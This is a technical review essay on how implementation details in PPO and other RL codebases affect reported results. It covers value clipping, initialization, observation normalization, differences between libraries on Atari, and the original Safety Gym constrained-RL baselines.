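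Programmers still use value clipping. *Agentic Robot Creation through Generation, Verification, and Revision* (2026) lists it as enabled in its default PPO settings, which come from the robotics library RSL-RL. *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control* (2026) also enables it for seven simulated control tasks. Both use 4,096 parallel simulators and adjust the learning rate to the measured KL divergence, a setup that neither the ablation nor the Google study tested. Value clipping may do less harm in this setup, but the 2020 evidence gives no reason to expect it to help.

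The studies may disagree about annealing because they measured success differently. Engstrom and colleagues compared rewards at the end of training, while Andrychowicz and colleagues averaged rewards over the whole run. If annealing raised an otherwise level reward by 20 percent during only the last quarter of training, the final reward would show a 20 percent gain, but the average would show a gain of 5 percent. Safe RL papers that report final reward and final cost also measure performance at the end of training, so the Google result does not justify treating annealing as unimportant in those papers.

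Engstrom and colleagues switched orthogonal initialization and layer-specific scales on and off together in their ablation. Andrychowicz and colleagues varied them separately and found that orthogonal, Glorot and LeCun initialization, three common ways to draw starting weights, performed about equally well. Only the two He schemes did worse. The scale of the policy's last layer mattered far more, so the gain that Engstrom and colleagues measured probably came mostly from scaling that layer by 0.01, not from the orthogonal matrices.

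### Why the first actions matter

On these tasks, the policy network outputs a mean μ for each joint of the robot, and the program draws the action from a normal distribution around μ with standard deviation σ. The simulator accepts values between −1 and 1. According to the ICLR Blog Track article, Baselines clips values outside this range before sending them to the simulator but stores the unclipped values for training.

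In an example with one joint and σ = 0.5, suppose an action of 0.5 would earn the most reward. One policy starts with a mean of 0 and draws −0.4 and 0.4, which the simulator executes as drawn. The second action earns more, and the advantages are −1 and +1. Another policy starts with a mean of 2 and draws 1.6 and 2.4. The simulator executes both as 1, so they earn the same reward and get the same advantage, say −1.

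For a normal distribution, the derivative of log π(a|s) with respect to the mean is (a − μ)/σ². The policy gradient averages this derivative times the advantage. For the policy that starts at 0, this gives

½[(−0.4/0.25)(−1) + (0.4/0.25)(+1)] = 1.6

and for the policy that starts at 2,

½[(−0.4/0.25)(−1) + (0.4/0.25)(−1)] = 0

The first policy moves towards 0.5. The second stays where it is, although its actions are much too large. It can learn the right direction only from draws below 1, which make up 2.3 percent of the total.

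A large σ causes a milder version of the same problem. Baselines starts with a σ of 1, which puts 32 percent of draws out of bounds even if the mean is zero. For a robot with six joints, all six actions stay within bounds on only 10 percent of steps. With a σ of 0.5, that share rises to 76 percent.

This arithmetic fits what Andrychowicz and colleagues observed. They advise starting with a mean near zero in every state and a fairly small σ, and they recommend making the last layer's weights 100 times smaller to achieve this. Of the four values of σ they tried (0.1, 0.5, 1 and 2), 0.5 did best on four tasks, while higher values worked better on Hopper. Passing actions through a hyperbolic tangent instead of clipping them raised the score on HalfCheetah by 30 percent. The tangent turns 1.6 and 2.4 into 0.92 and 0.98, so the two actions remain slightly different, but the team suspects the gain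 came mostly from smaller initial actions.

Studies of other algorithms have found similar results. *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (2021) examined DDPG-type agents, which learn by passing gradients through a hyperbolic tangent. All runs seemed to start with actions close to −1 or 1, where the tangent is nearly flat and the gradients are tiny. Most runs recovered, but some kept performing poorly, which accounted for part of the variation between seeds. In *PolicyFlow* (2026), a policy for the simulated four-legged robot ANYmal-D learned best when its output layer started at exactly zero and its other layers started with ordinary random weights. That policy does not sample actions from a normal distribution as PPO does, so the result supports the general idea but not any particular σ.

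The gains may reflect faster learning more than better final performance. The 66 percent gain on Humanoid is in the average score over two million steps, and an agent that starts badly may catch up later. In the more complex environments of *How to Make Deep RL Work in Practice* (2020), Kaiming initialization (another name for He) slowed learning but ended almost as high as orthogonal initialization. In a constrained task, a slow start can matter even if the agent recovers, because its early actions also determine its early costs.

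### Choices that made little difference

The scale of the value network's last layer mattered much less than the policy's. Whether the program learned one σ for all states or computed one for each state made no clear difference. Clipping the normalized observations helped little, and clipping gradients helped slightly at any threshold. Special treatment of episodes that end at the time limit had no visible effect, probably because the limit was 1,000 steps. Entropy bonuses and KL penalties helped only on HalfCheetah.

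Adam and RMSprop, the two optimizers in the study, also performed about equally well. But optimizers with similar typical scores can differ in reliability. *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality* (2026) compared two PPO programs that differed only in using Adam or its variant RAdam. Each trained on 80 generated control problems with known optimal solutions. The variance of the agents' relative shortfall from the optimum differed between the programs by a factor of about 2.6, far more than chance would explain under the test's assumptions.

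The Google study compared PPO's clipped objective with five other policy losses, and PPO did best on four tasks and near the top on HalfCheetah. Plain policy gradient did poorly, but the study's code trained the policy and value networks for the same number of passes. It therefore did not allow for the setup in which Wang and colleagues later matched PPO, with many value updates for each policy step. TRPO was not among the six losses, so the findings apply more directly to PPO-Lagrangian than to TRPO-Lagrangian or CPO, which do not use Adam to update the policy.

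### Higher scores and harder tuning

A 95th percentile shows what a choice can achieve after some tuning on each task. Many papers instead run an algorithm with one fixed setting on every task, and a choice that looks good with per-task tuning can look bad with a fixed setting. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024) measured the difference for PPO in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*.

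Their method first rescales the average return p(e, h) of setting h on task e:

Γ(e, h) = (p(e, h) − p₅(e)) / (p₉₅(e) − p₅(e))

Here p₅ and p₉₅ are the 5th and 95th percentiles of all results on that task. The method then computes two scores. The tuned score P takes the best setting for each task separately and averages over tasks. The fixed score F takes the single setting with the best average. Sensitivity is the difference:

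Φ = P − F

Suppose one setting scores 0.9 on HalfCheetah and 0.3 on Swimmer, and another scores 0.5 and 0.8. Tuning each task separately gives P = (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85. The best fixed setting is the second, with F = (0.5 + 0.8)/2 = 0.65, so sensitivity is P − F = 0.20.

Adkins and colleagues compared plain PPO with six normalization variants on five tasks in Brax, a simulator that runs on graphics processors. They tried five values each for the policy's learning rate, the value network's learning rate, the entropy coefficient and the GAE factor, which gave 625 settings. They ran each of the seven algorithms 200 times per setting on each task, for a total of more than 4.3 million runs.

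No variant both raised the tuned score and lowered sensitivity. All three forms of advantage normalization raised both. The usual form raised the tuned score more than sensitivity. The other two, which use a technique from DreamerV3 and divide advantages by the gap between a high and a low percentile of recent returns, raised sensitivity more than the tuned score.

This difference determines whether normalization helps a researcher who doesn't tune for each task. Since F = P − Φ, the usual form raises the fixed score, while percentile scaling raises the tuned score but lowers the fixed one. Researchers who tune their own method on every task but run the baselines with one default setting could credit percentile scaling with an improvement that would disappear under equal tuning.

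The sensitivity comes from how much the listed value-network learning rate varied between tasks. With the usual advantage normalization, it was 0.001 for HalfCheetah and 0.00001 for Swimmer, a hundredfold difference, while plain PPO needed only a tenfold difference. The gains were also uneven, with average return rising from 33 to 41 on Swimmer and from 761 to 825 on Walker2d, hardly changing on Hopper, and falling from 39 to 37 on Ant.

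These results do not match the Google study's advice. Andrychowicz and colleagues found observation normalization crucial and advantage normalization unimportant. In the Brax experiment, observation normalization changed the listed returns by less than 3 percent on every task, and may have lowered sensitivity slightly, while advantage normalization had the larger effect. The choice of tasks cannot fully explain the difference, because Ant, HalfCheetah and Walker2d appear in both studies. Adkins and colleagues also used wider networks, searched more settings, and always included an entropy bonus, which the Google study's base configuration lacked. A safe RL codebase may resemble either study's program, so its designers cannot simply copy one study's ranking of choices.

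The sensitivity measure depends on the set of tasks and the grid of settings, and the team excluded settings in which more than 10 percent of runs diverged. But dropping any one of the five tasks left the variants in mostly the same positions relative to plain PPO. Like the Google study, this experiment had no cost limit, so its results don't show how normalization affects the tuning of a multiplier.

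Tuning can also change how algorithms rank against each other. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) studied offline learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed dataset. Across 49 datasets, BCQ ranked above IQL with settings based on the original papers, but below it after both were tuned. They also found that the importance of the learning rate varied substantially between datasets, so a search that suits one benchmark may focus on the wrong settings in another.

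## Five PPO programs tested on the same games

Engstrom and colleagues and the Google team each built a program that let them switch individual code-level choices on and off. Most researchers instead download an existing PPO codebase. In *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) tested whether the choice of codebase matters. They ran five codebases on 56 Atari video games with matched hyperparameters (user-chosen settings such as the learning rate). The five were the original, OpenAI Baselines, and the four most popular PPO libraries still actively maintained, which were RLlib, Stable Baselines3, Tianshou and CleanRL.

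### Testing programs that involve chance

In differential testing, a method from software engineering, a tester gives two programs the same input and checks whether their outputs agree. Even a single PPO program produces different agents with different random seeds, so Hundal and colleagues treated the hyperparameters as the input and the scores from many trials as the output. For each program, they trained five agents on each game, 280 in total.

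To compare games with different point scales, they converted each agent's average reward over its last 100 training episodes:

score = (agent − random play) / (human − random play)

If random play earns 10 points and a professional human tester earns 110, an agent with 160 points scores 1.5. Any score above 1 counts as superhuman.

The team estimated the uncertainty with a stratified bootstrap, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) recommends for experiments with few runs. Suppose five agents score 0.8, 0.9, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 on a game, so 60 percent are superhuman. The computer draws five scores at random from these, and may draw the same one more than once. A draw of 0.8, 0.8, 0.9, 1.1 and 1.3 would put the share at 40 percent. The computer does this separately for each game, so that each always contributes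 the same number of scores, which is what "stratified" means. It then calculates the overall share and repeats all of this thousands of times. The middle 95 percent of the results form the confidence interval.

Hundal and colleagues also estimated how often one program beats another. For each game, they compared every trial of one program with every trial of the other, counted ties as half a win, and averaged the share of wins across all games. They called a program better if the confidence interval for this average excluded 0.5 and its upper end exceeded 0.75.

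### Two programs far behind

Stable Baselines3, CleanRL and Baselines reached superhuman scores in half of their trials. RLlib and Tianshou did so in less than 15 percent. On Breakout, a game in which the player breaks bricks with a ball, the first three programs averaged between 407 and 418 points, while Tianshou averaged 20.4 and RLlib 1.9.

Tianshou's low scores may come from how the program recorded them. Its developers traced the problem to a misleading code example in their repository, though Hundal and colleagues don't explain what was wrong with it. Tianshou scored about as well as the leaders on Pong, Freeway and Enduro, where every reward is a single point. On BattleZone, where a hit earns a thousand points or more, it averaged 3.9 and the leaders about 20,000. As the ICLR Blog Track article describes, PPO programs for Atari usually replace each reward with +1, 0 or −1 and treat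 each lost life as the end of an episode. A program that recorded these altered rewards would produce scores like Tianshou's. In Breakout, a wall has 108 bricks worth 432 points in total, and the player has five lives. At 20.4 bricks per life, an agent would clear 102 bricks in a game, which fits Tianshou's own published score of about 400.

This explanation doesn't work for RLlib, which also lost Pong by nearly the maximum margin. Its repository lists 201 points on Breakout, about a hundred times its average in this test. Hundal and colleagues acknowledge that they may have configured RLlib incorrectly, and its developers had not responded to their report. The gap between the two groups is therefore weak evidence that these libraries contain worse versions of PPO, but it shows that a researcher who follows a library's examples could easily end up with a misleadingly weak baseline.

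### Nine games and one confirmed cause

Over all 56 games, none of the three leading programs was better than the others. Hundal and colleagues then tested each game separately with an analysis of variance, which compares the differences between the programs' averages with the variation among each program's trials. They found significant differences on nine.

They looked for causes in the source code and found that the programs had different limits on episode length. Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL stopped an episode after 108,000 frames, about half an hour of play. Baselines used an older game library with a higher limit. They lowered that limit to 108,000 frames and retrained the Baselines agents.

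| Game | Stable Baselines3 | CleanRL | Baselines | Baselines with the 108,000-frame limit | Still significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 881,192 | 946,388 | 2,088,141 | 848,218 | no |
| Double Dunk | −2.7 | −3.4 | −13.4 | −3.0 | no |
| Tennis | −4.2 | −4.2 | −14.2 | −3.9 | no |
| Chopper Command | 5,519 | 6,057 | 841 | 914 | yes |
| Gopher | 1,521 | 4,946 | 4,752 | 5,086 | yes |
| Krull | 10,370 | 9,589 | 9,536 | 9,654 | yes |
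| Robotank | 19.8 | 9.5 | 13.9 | 12.7 | yes |
| Video Pinball | 37,963 | 55,678 | 48,812 | 72,581 | yes |
| Zaxxon | 10,241 | 5,548 | 6,025 | 6,686 | yes |

The new limit removed the difference on three games. On Atlantis, it cut Baselines' score by more than half. An agent that survives longer has more time to collect points, so part of its lead probably came from longer episodes rather than better play. The same problem could affect a constrained task whose cost limit applies to a whole episode. A policy that acts unsafely in 2.5 percent of its steps has a cost of 25 in an episode of 1,000 steps and 50 in one of 2,000.

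Two other differences in the code did not explain the gaps in scores. Baselines used a different function for gradient clipping and averaged gradients over several processes. The team switched off clipping in all three programs and, in a separate test, switched off averaging in Baselines. The gaps remained in both tests.

That left six games without an explanation. The developers of Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL later pointed to two more differences, in value clipping and how the programs handle time limits, but Hundal and colleagues did not test them. One cause probably can't explain all six games, because Stable Baselines3's results differ from those of the other two programs on Gopher, Krull, Robotank and Zaxxon, whereas Baselines is the outlier on Chopper Command.

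The count of nine is uncertain. With 56 tests at the 5 percent level, about three would be significant by chance even if the programs were identical. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends correcting for this when a study makes many comparisons. The simplest method, the Bonferroni correction, divides 5 percent by 56, which requires a p-value below about 0.0009. Only Atlantis, Chopper Command, Double Dunk and Krull meet that standard, and only Chopper Command does after the change to the episode limit. But the correction can also discard real effects. Tennis fails it even though the new limit raised Baselines' average there by ten points.

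With five trials per game, a test can also miss large differences. On Yars' Revenge, CleanRL averaged 43,312 points and Stable Baselines3 averaged 22,769, but the difference was not statistically significant. *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) covers 100 PPO runs on each of 59 simulated control tasks, and on some tasks the scores cluster around two peaks. If half of all runs end up near each peak, all five runs in a sample will land near the same peak about 6 percent of the time. Agarwal and colleagues advise against significance tests partly because readers take a nonsignificant result as proof that there is no effect.

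Libraries also differ in game settings other than episode limits. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, reports that losing a life ends the episode by default in CleanRL and Stable Baselines3 but not in Dopamine or Gymnasium. This setting had a large effect on scores in his experiments with DQN, an older algorithm for Atari games. Settings like these belong to the game software, so a paper can list every PPO hyperparameter and still leave them out.

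### Ablations and codebase comparisons

An ablation can isolate the effect of a single choice on reward, but two codebases usually differ in many choices at once. Comparing two programs that differ in ten yes-or-no choices tests only two of the 1,024 possible combinations. If their rewards differ, at least one of the ten choices matters, but the comparison can't show which. The choices may matter even if the rewards are equal, because one could add 300 points while another takes 300 away.

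In a small ablation, Hundal and colleagues changed only the episode limit in Baselines, so they could name it as a cause. Their gradient-clipping test shows only that the gaps do not depend on clipping. Clipping could still raise or lower the scores of all three programs.

However, comparing codebases can reveal differences that nobody thought to test, such as the episode limit, which is not among the nine additions that Engstrom and colleagues listed. Matching hyperparameters doesn't remove such differences. In a pilot study with five DQN programs, Hundal and colleagues found that Stable Baselines3 began to reduce its rate of random exploration immediately, while Dopamine began much later with the same hyperparameters.

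The ICLR Blog Track article lists 37 details of the PPO code in Baselines so that programmers can reproduce that code's results, and it states that it does no ablations. Yet *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites it for the claim that omitting any of the 37 materially changes the results. The article contains no evidence for this claim, and one of the 37 entries is a set of debugging variables, which only record what happens during training.

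### Changes within the official code

The catalogue also documents that OpenAI's own PPO code changed over time. OpenAI released it in July 2017, published a rewritten version that November, and made its last change in January 2020. The average scores differ between versions:

| Baselines version | Breakout | Pong | BeamRider | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | 275 | 20.7 | 1,590 | about 1,750 |
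| 2018 | 114 | 13.7 | 1,299 | 1,669 |
| January 2020 | 409 | 20.6 | 2,628 | 2,149 |

In a paper, "PPO from OpenAI Baselines" could therefore refer to a program that scores 114 on Breakout or one that scores 409. These scores come from separate experiments, so changes to the code may not account for the whole difference. The 2017 scores are from the PPO paper, the 2018 scores from the project's documentation, and the 2020 scores from new runs for the catalogue.

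The number of processors in the computer could also affect the result, because by default the 2020 version ran in parallel one copy of a game for each processor. Each copy contributed 128 steps to a batch, so a machine with 8 processors trained on batches of 1,024 steps and one with 32 processors on batches of 4,096. For the new Atari runs, the catalogue's team fixed the number of copies at eight, as in the PPO paper.

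The catalogue also helps explain why three of the five programs performed similarly. The developers of Stable Baselines3 and CleanRL deliberately matched the details of the 2020 version of Baselines. The similar results show that programmers can reproduce PPO closely if they copy its details, but not that programs written independently from the PPO paper would perform alike.

### Evidence from simulated robots

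Atari games differ from the continuous-control tasks common in safe reinforcement learning. An Atari agent sees images and picks from a short list of joystick moves, whereas a simulated robot usually receives a list of measurements and outputs a number for each joint. The catalogue also lists nine code details that apply only to Atari and nine for robot tasks, the latter including observation normalization and reward scaling. The sizes of the gaps on Atari are therefore a poor guide to the gaps to expect on robots.

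The main evidence for robots is older. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) were the first to compare codebases this way. They ran three TRPO programs with five seeds each. The table gives the average return and its standard error.

| TRPO program | Hopper | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|
| Original TRPO code | 2,674 ± 227 | 1,939 ± 140 |
| rllab | 1,303 ± 89 | 834 ± 317 |
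| OpenAI Baselines | 2,828 ± 70 | 205 ± 256 |

Baselines had the highest average on Hopper and the lowest on HalfCheetah, so neither task alone could show which program was better. Engstrom and colleagues built their ablation on this observation. But Henderson and colleagues had not fully matched the settings. rllab predicted values with a linear function because it offered no neural network for this. In their plotted comparison, rllab and the original code also used batches of 20,000 steps, while the Baselines default was 5,000. Some of the gap between programs may come from these known differences rather than hidden ones.

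Hundal and colleagues also tested whether changing the codebase can alter a study's conclusions. They repeated three experiments from *Reproducibility of Benchmarked Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks for Continuous Control* (Islam, Gomrokchi and colleagues, 2017). The experiments used HalfCheetah and DDPG, an algorithm that learns from a store of past experience. Islam and colleagues used the code of an earlier project, Q-Prop, while Hundal and colleagues used Stable Baselines3.

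The original study found that a network with layers of 400 and 300 units did best, that leaving rewards unscaled beat scaling them, and that a batch size of 128 beat smaller batches. Only the batch size result held up. In the retest, the large network did no better than one with two layers of 100 units, and no reward scale beat the others. Hundal and colleagues describe these two results as flipped, but in both cases the original winner tied rather than lost.

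The network size result is also less certain than the reward scale result, because the text of the original study lists two layers of 64 units where the replication has 100. Chance may have contributed too. When Islam and colleagues split ten TRPO runs with identical settings into two groups of five, the groups' average learning curves on HalfCheetah differed significantly.

Many papers assume that codebases are interchangeable. Hundal and colleagues identified 23, published between 2017 and 2024, that either replaced an algorithm's original program with another or switched between programs within their own experiments. Sixteen came from two major conferences in 2023, NeurIPS and ICML. The team repeated experiments from only one of the 23 papers, so the count doesn't show that the papers' conclusions are wrong. The risk of a wrong conclusion is greatest where a paper reports a small difference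 between methods that ran on different code.

In *How Stable are Baselines*, a master's thesis at Leiden University, Janssens (2025) compared PPO, TD3 and SAC in Stable Baselines3, CleanRL and TorchRL. The same algorithm sometimes performed significantly differently between libraries, even with the same hyperparameters. The ranking of the three algorithms mostly stayed the same, but it changed when each library used its own defaults. For constrained methods, which also exist in several libraries, a ranking from one library with matched settings may therefore be more reliable than one that combines default results from several.

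## The original Safety Gym baselines

The experiments described so far had no cost limit. In 2019, Ray and colleagues released Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks with a separate cost for unsafe behaviour, along with baseline scores for constrained methods. The Safety Starter Agents repository contains the code behind those scores, according to OpenAI's release announcement, *Safety Gym* (2019). The later benchmark *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) still includes this code in its comparisons.

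### Tasks, training and tuning

Safety Gym has three robots. Point moves in a plane with one motor for turning and one for driving, Car has two independently driven wheels, and Doggo has four legs with three joints each. The three tasks are reaching a series of goals, pressing a series of buttons, and pushing a box to a target. Each of the nine combinations of robot and task has two levels with obstacles, which makes 18 constrained environments. Nine more environments have no obstacles, so researchers can check whether an agent can learn the task at all. The layout changes at random in every episode, so an agent cannot succeed by memorizing a route.

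Each unsafe step, such as one in which the robot enters a hazard zone or touches a fragile vase, has a cost of 1. Ray and colleagues trained five algorithms: PPO and TRPO, which do not use the cost, and PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO, which had to keep it below a limit of 25 per episode. All five used separate policy and value networks, each with two hidden layers of 256 hyperbolic tangent (tanh) units.

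| | Point and Car | Doggo |
|---|---|---|
| Steps per batch | 30,000 | 60,000 |
| Episodes per batch | 30 | 60 |
| Total steps | 10 million | 100 million |
| Batches per run | about 333 | about 1,667 |

With three random seeds per task, this comes to 270 runs, or 54 for each algorithm. Three seeds give a rough estimate at best. On a task with two equally common score peaks, like those in *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, all three runs will land near the same peak 25 percent of the time.

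Ray and colleagues tuned the settings by hand for each class of algorithm until performance was reasonable. They caution that the results do not indicate the best performance each class could reach. They don't say how many settings they tried for each class, so a performance gap between two algorithms may partly reflect how much tuning each one got.

### What the PPO code left out

Ray and colleagues write that their PPO builds on OpenAI's Spinning Up program, which uses early stopping in place of other regularizers common in PPO code. They do not name those regularizers. SourcePulse's *safety-starter-agents*, a third-party summary of the repository, lists observation normalization, reward normalization and the clipped value loss as features of OpenAI Baselines that this PPO omits. It describes the design as favouring a straightforward comparison between the algorithms over the sample efficiency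 of each one.

Early stopping ends the policy update once the average KL divergence passes a target value. OpenAI's documented defaults for Spinning Up are a target of 0.01 and at most 80 policy steps per batch. The default learning rate is fixed at 0.0003, although Engstrom and colleagues found annealing it to be one of the most valuable additions.

With those defaults, 333 batches allow at most about 27,000 policy steps. The PPO paper's settings, 320 policy steps for every 2,048 steps of experience, would give about 1.6 million over the same 10 million steps of experience, though each would use a much smaller minibatch. Ray and colleagues may have changed the defaults when they tuned by hand, but a program like this probably learns more slowly than Baselines. The KL rule also makes this PPO more like TRPO, since both limit the average divergence at each update.

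The three omissions probably differ in importance. Leaving out the clipped value loss may even have helped, because Andrychowicz and colleagues found value clipping harmful at every threshold. Wang and colleagues found that reward scaling matters less when the value network gets many updates per batch, and Spinning Up defaults to 80 updates. Observation normalization is therefore the omission most likely to have lowered the scores, and Andrychowicz and colleagues recommend always using it.

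### The scores

Ray and colleagues divided each result by that of their own unconstrained PPO on the same task:

normalized return = J_r / J_r,PPO

normalized violation = max(0, J_c − d) / max(10⁻⁶, J_c,PPO − d)

normalized cost rate = ρ_c / ρ_c,PPO

The cost rate ρ_c is the total cost during training divided by the total number of steps. It reflects unsafe behaviour over the whole run, whereas the other two measures describe the final policy. The table gives the averages over all 18 tasks.

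| | Return | Violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.094 | 1.132 | 1.004 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.026 | 0.245 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.331 | 0.018 | 0.265 |
| CPO | 0.784 | 0.593 | 0.646 |

Under the benchmark's rules, an agent that breaks the cost limit ranks below every agent that meets it, whatever its return. CPO therefore ranks below both Lagrangian methods, even though it earned more than twice their return. Its violations, which Ray and colleagues attribute to approximation errors, contradicted the 2017 paper that introduced CPO. The small violations of the Lagrangian methods may be mostly noise. The formula counts costs above the limit but ignores costs below it, so an agent whose cost fluctuates around the limit of 25 still gets a positive violation score.

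TRPO earned 9 percent more than PPO on average, and TRPO-Lagrangian earned 38 percent more than PPO-Lagrangian. Both leads depend heavily on the robot:

| Return | Point | Car | Doggo |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| TRPO | 1.436 | 1.158 | 0.688 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.348 | 0.373 | 0.0 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.565 | 0.374 | 0.054 |
| CPO | 1.005 | 0.794 | 0.552 |

About 80 percent of TRPO-Lagrangian's lead over PPO-Lagrangian comes from the Point robot. On Car, the two Lagrangian methods tied, although TRPO beat PPO by 16 percent without a cost limit. On Doggo, PPO scored far higher than TRPO without a limit, but neither led to a useful constrained policy. The algorithm that did better without a cost limit therefore did not reliably do better with one.

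The choice of tasks can also widen the gap. Ray and colleagues recommend a set of six tasks, four of which use Point, for researchers with little computing power. On that set, TRPO-Lagrangian leads PPO-Lagrangian by 0.185, about twice its lead of 0.091 on all 18 tasks.

### How large observations affect a network

A Safety Gym robot senses obstacles through a simplified lidar and its own motion through instruments such as an accelerometer and a gyroscope. Ray and colleagues tried to keep these inputs small, ideally between −1 and 1 with a mean of zero. For example, they encoded angles as sines and cosines to avoid a jump from 359 degrees to 0. They later found that some inputs were still sometimes large, and suggest that shifting and scaling observations may help. Their PPO code did not include this step, which is called observation normalization.

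A large input can make a network almost insensitive to its other inputs. For example, a tanh unit might have two inputs, an accelerometer reading and a hazard sensor, each with a weight of 0.1. When the accelerometer reads 0, a change in the hazard sensor from 0 to 1 raises the unit's output from 0 to 0.0997. When the accelerometer reads 50, the same change raises the output from tanh(5.0) to tanh(5.1), an increase of 0.000016, which is about 6,000 times smaller. The unit is saturated, and it also learns slowly, because the gradient passing through it is multiplied by about 0.0002 instead of 0.99.

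In a constrained method, the same inputs feed the cost value network. If its units saturate, it cannot distinguish dangerous states from safe ones, and the cost advantages become unreliable. The multiplier λ still rises, because its update uses measured costs, not the network's predictions. The agent faces a growing penalty with little information about which actions cause the cost, and may learn to move less everywhere. This could contribute to the low returns of the Lagrangian methods in Safety Gym, though the published scores cannot confirm it.

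Inputs can also be too small. In the test problem MountainCar, a weak car must rock back and forth to climb a hill. Its position ranges from −1.2 to 0.6 but its velocity only from −0.07 to 0.07, so an untrained network hardly responds to velocity. *Low-Switching Policy Gradient with Exploration via Online Sensitivity Sampling* (2023) reports that earlier PPO-based exploration programs needed up to 10,000 episodes to learn a near-optimal policy for this problem, but only a few episodes with observation normalization. MountainCar has only two inputs, with very different ranges, so the benefit is probably smaller for a robot whose designers already kept most inputs between −1 and 1.

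Sun and colleagues tested PPO, TRPO and their own early-stopping algorithm, and found that normalizing observations or rewards changed little on Ant but had a large effect on Humanoid, and did no harm on either task. In the Brax experiment of Adkins and colleagues, observation normalization barely changed returns, which also suggests that the benefit depends on the simulator and the task.

### Statistics that change during training

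Observation normalization turns an input x into x_norm = (x − μ) / σ. The program updates the running mean μ and standard deviation σ as new observations arrive, which makes them part of the policy even though no gradient step changes them.

Suppose a policy's average action is 0.5 × x_norm. For x = 10, μ = 4 and σ = 2, the normalized input is 3 and the average action is 1.5. If new data move μ to 5 and σ to 2.5, the average action falls to 1.0 with no change in the network's weights. For a normal distribution with a fixed standard deviation of 0.5, the KL divergence between the two policies is

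(1.5 − 1.0)² / (2 × 0.5²) = 0.5

or fifty times Spinning Up's target of 0.01. Shifts this large occur mainly at the start of training. With batches of equal size, the second batch contributes half of the running mean, but the 300th contributes only a three-hundredth.

If a program updates μ and σ after storing the old action probabilities but before computing the new ones, PPO's ratios will differ from 1 before the first gradient step, and early stopping may halt the policy update almost immediately. Holding μ and σ fixed until the policy update is over avoids this. But updating them afterward changes the policy, so the next batch comes from a policy that was never checked against the KL limit, and that policy's cost can differ from the algorithm's estimate.

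In safe reinforcement learning, the statistics also depend on how careful the agent is. For example, a hazard sensor might read 0.8 near a hazard and 0 elsewhere. If the robot is near a hazard in 10 percent of the recorded steps, μ is 0.08 and σ is 0.24, so a reading of 0.8 is normalized to 3. If that share falls to 1 percent, the same reading is normalized to almost 10, the usual limit for observation clipping. The network therefore gets a stronger signal for the same hazard when the robot is near hazards less often. This might make the agent more cautious or push units into saturation, depending on the weights.

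Rare or constant inputs cause other problems. *Learning to Run challenge solutions* (2018) describes a team that trained a simulated human leg model with the PPO code from Baselines. Some inputs, such as muscle strength, never changed, so their standard deviation was zero, and the program passed them to the network unscaled. The team eventually switched off automatic normalization and scaled each input by hand.

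Fixed statistics avoid the drift but may fit later data badly. *SimBa* (2024) compared several normalization methods for SAC, an algorithm that learns from a store of past experience, with five seeds per experiment. Running statistics worked as well as statistics computed in advance from an expert's data, while statistics frozen after the first 5,000 steps worked less well. Normalizing each observation on arrival and storing the result also worked less well, because identical observations then had different stored values. PPO discards its data after each update, which confines such inconsistencies to a single batch. Symlog, one of the variants that Adkins and colleagues tested, needs no statistics. It replaces x with sign(x) × ln(|x| + 1), which turns 50 into 3.9.

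Running statistics also complicate evaluation. Programs often keep them in a wrapper around the simulator, separate from the network's weights. Suppose a researcher saves only the weights of an agent that trained with μ = 40 and σ = 10. The network received a reading of 50 as 1 during training but receives it as 50 in the test. The agent will act differently, so its measured cost is a poor estimate of the cost of the policy that met the limit during training. To avoid this, the researcher must save μ and σ with the weights and hold them constant during the test.

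### Whether the omissions explain TRPO's lead

The ablation by Engstrom and colleagues suggests that the missing additions could affect how PPO compares with TRPO. On their three tasks, TRPO without additions earned 73 to 85 percent of full PPO's reward, but 87 to 102 percent of the reward of PPO-M, which also lacked the additions. Removing them from PPO therefore brought the two algorithms roughly level. Given this result, TRPO's overall score of 1.094 in Safety Gym is unsurprising, but its 44 percent lead on Point needs a further explanation.

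Large observations should disturb PPO more than TRPO. For example, a policy's average action might be w × x, where w is a weight and x is the observation, with an action standard deviation of 0.5. PPO uses Adam, which changes w by roughly the learning rate at each step, whatever the size of the gradient. With a learning rate of 0.0003, the average action moves by about 0.0003 if x is 1 and by 0.015 if x is 50. TRPO scales the change in w to reach its KL limit. With a limit of 0.01, the average action moves by about 0.07 in both cases.

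Early stopping makes the problem worse for PPO, because a large input can push the KL divergence to its threshold before the network has learned much from a small one. Suppose the policy has two inputs, an accelerometer that always reads 50 and a hazard sensor that always reads 1, and every gradient step raises both weights. The average action moves by 0.0153 per step, almost entirely because of the accelerometer. After five steps, the KL divergence reaches 0.012 and the update stops, with the weight on the hazard sensor changed by only 0.0015. If both inputs were 1, all 80 steps would stay within the threshold and that weight would change by 0.024, sixteen times as much.

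This calculation assumes a one-layer policy with constant inputs, whereas large readings occur only occasionally in Safety Gym. TRPO's networks can also saturate, and its value network also has to learn from unscaled inputs. The results for Doggo suggest that observation scale is not the only cause, because PPO beat TRPO there even though Doggo has more joints and sensors than the other robots. However, Doggo's runs lasted ten times as long, and in the trust-region-layers experiments, PPO without most additions started slowly but often caught up by the end.

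Missing code-level additions, such as observation normalization, are a plausible reason for PPO's poor results on Point and Car, but hand-tuning and the small number of seeds could also be causes. Training PPO and TRPO on Safety Gym, each with and without observation normalization, would settle the question, but Ray and colleagues trained only one version of each.

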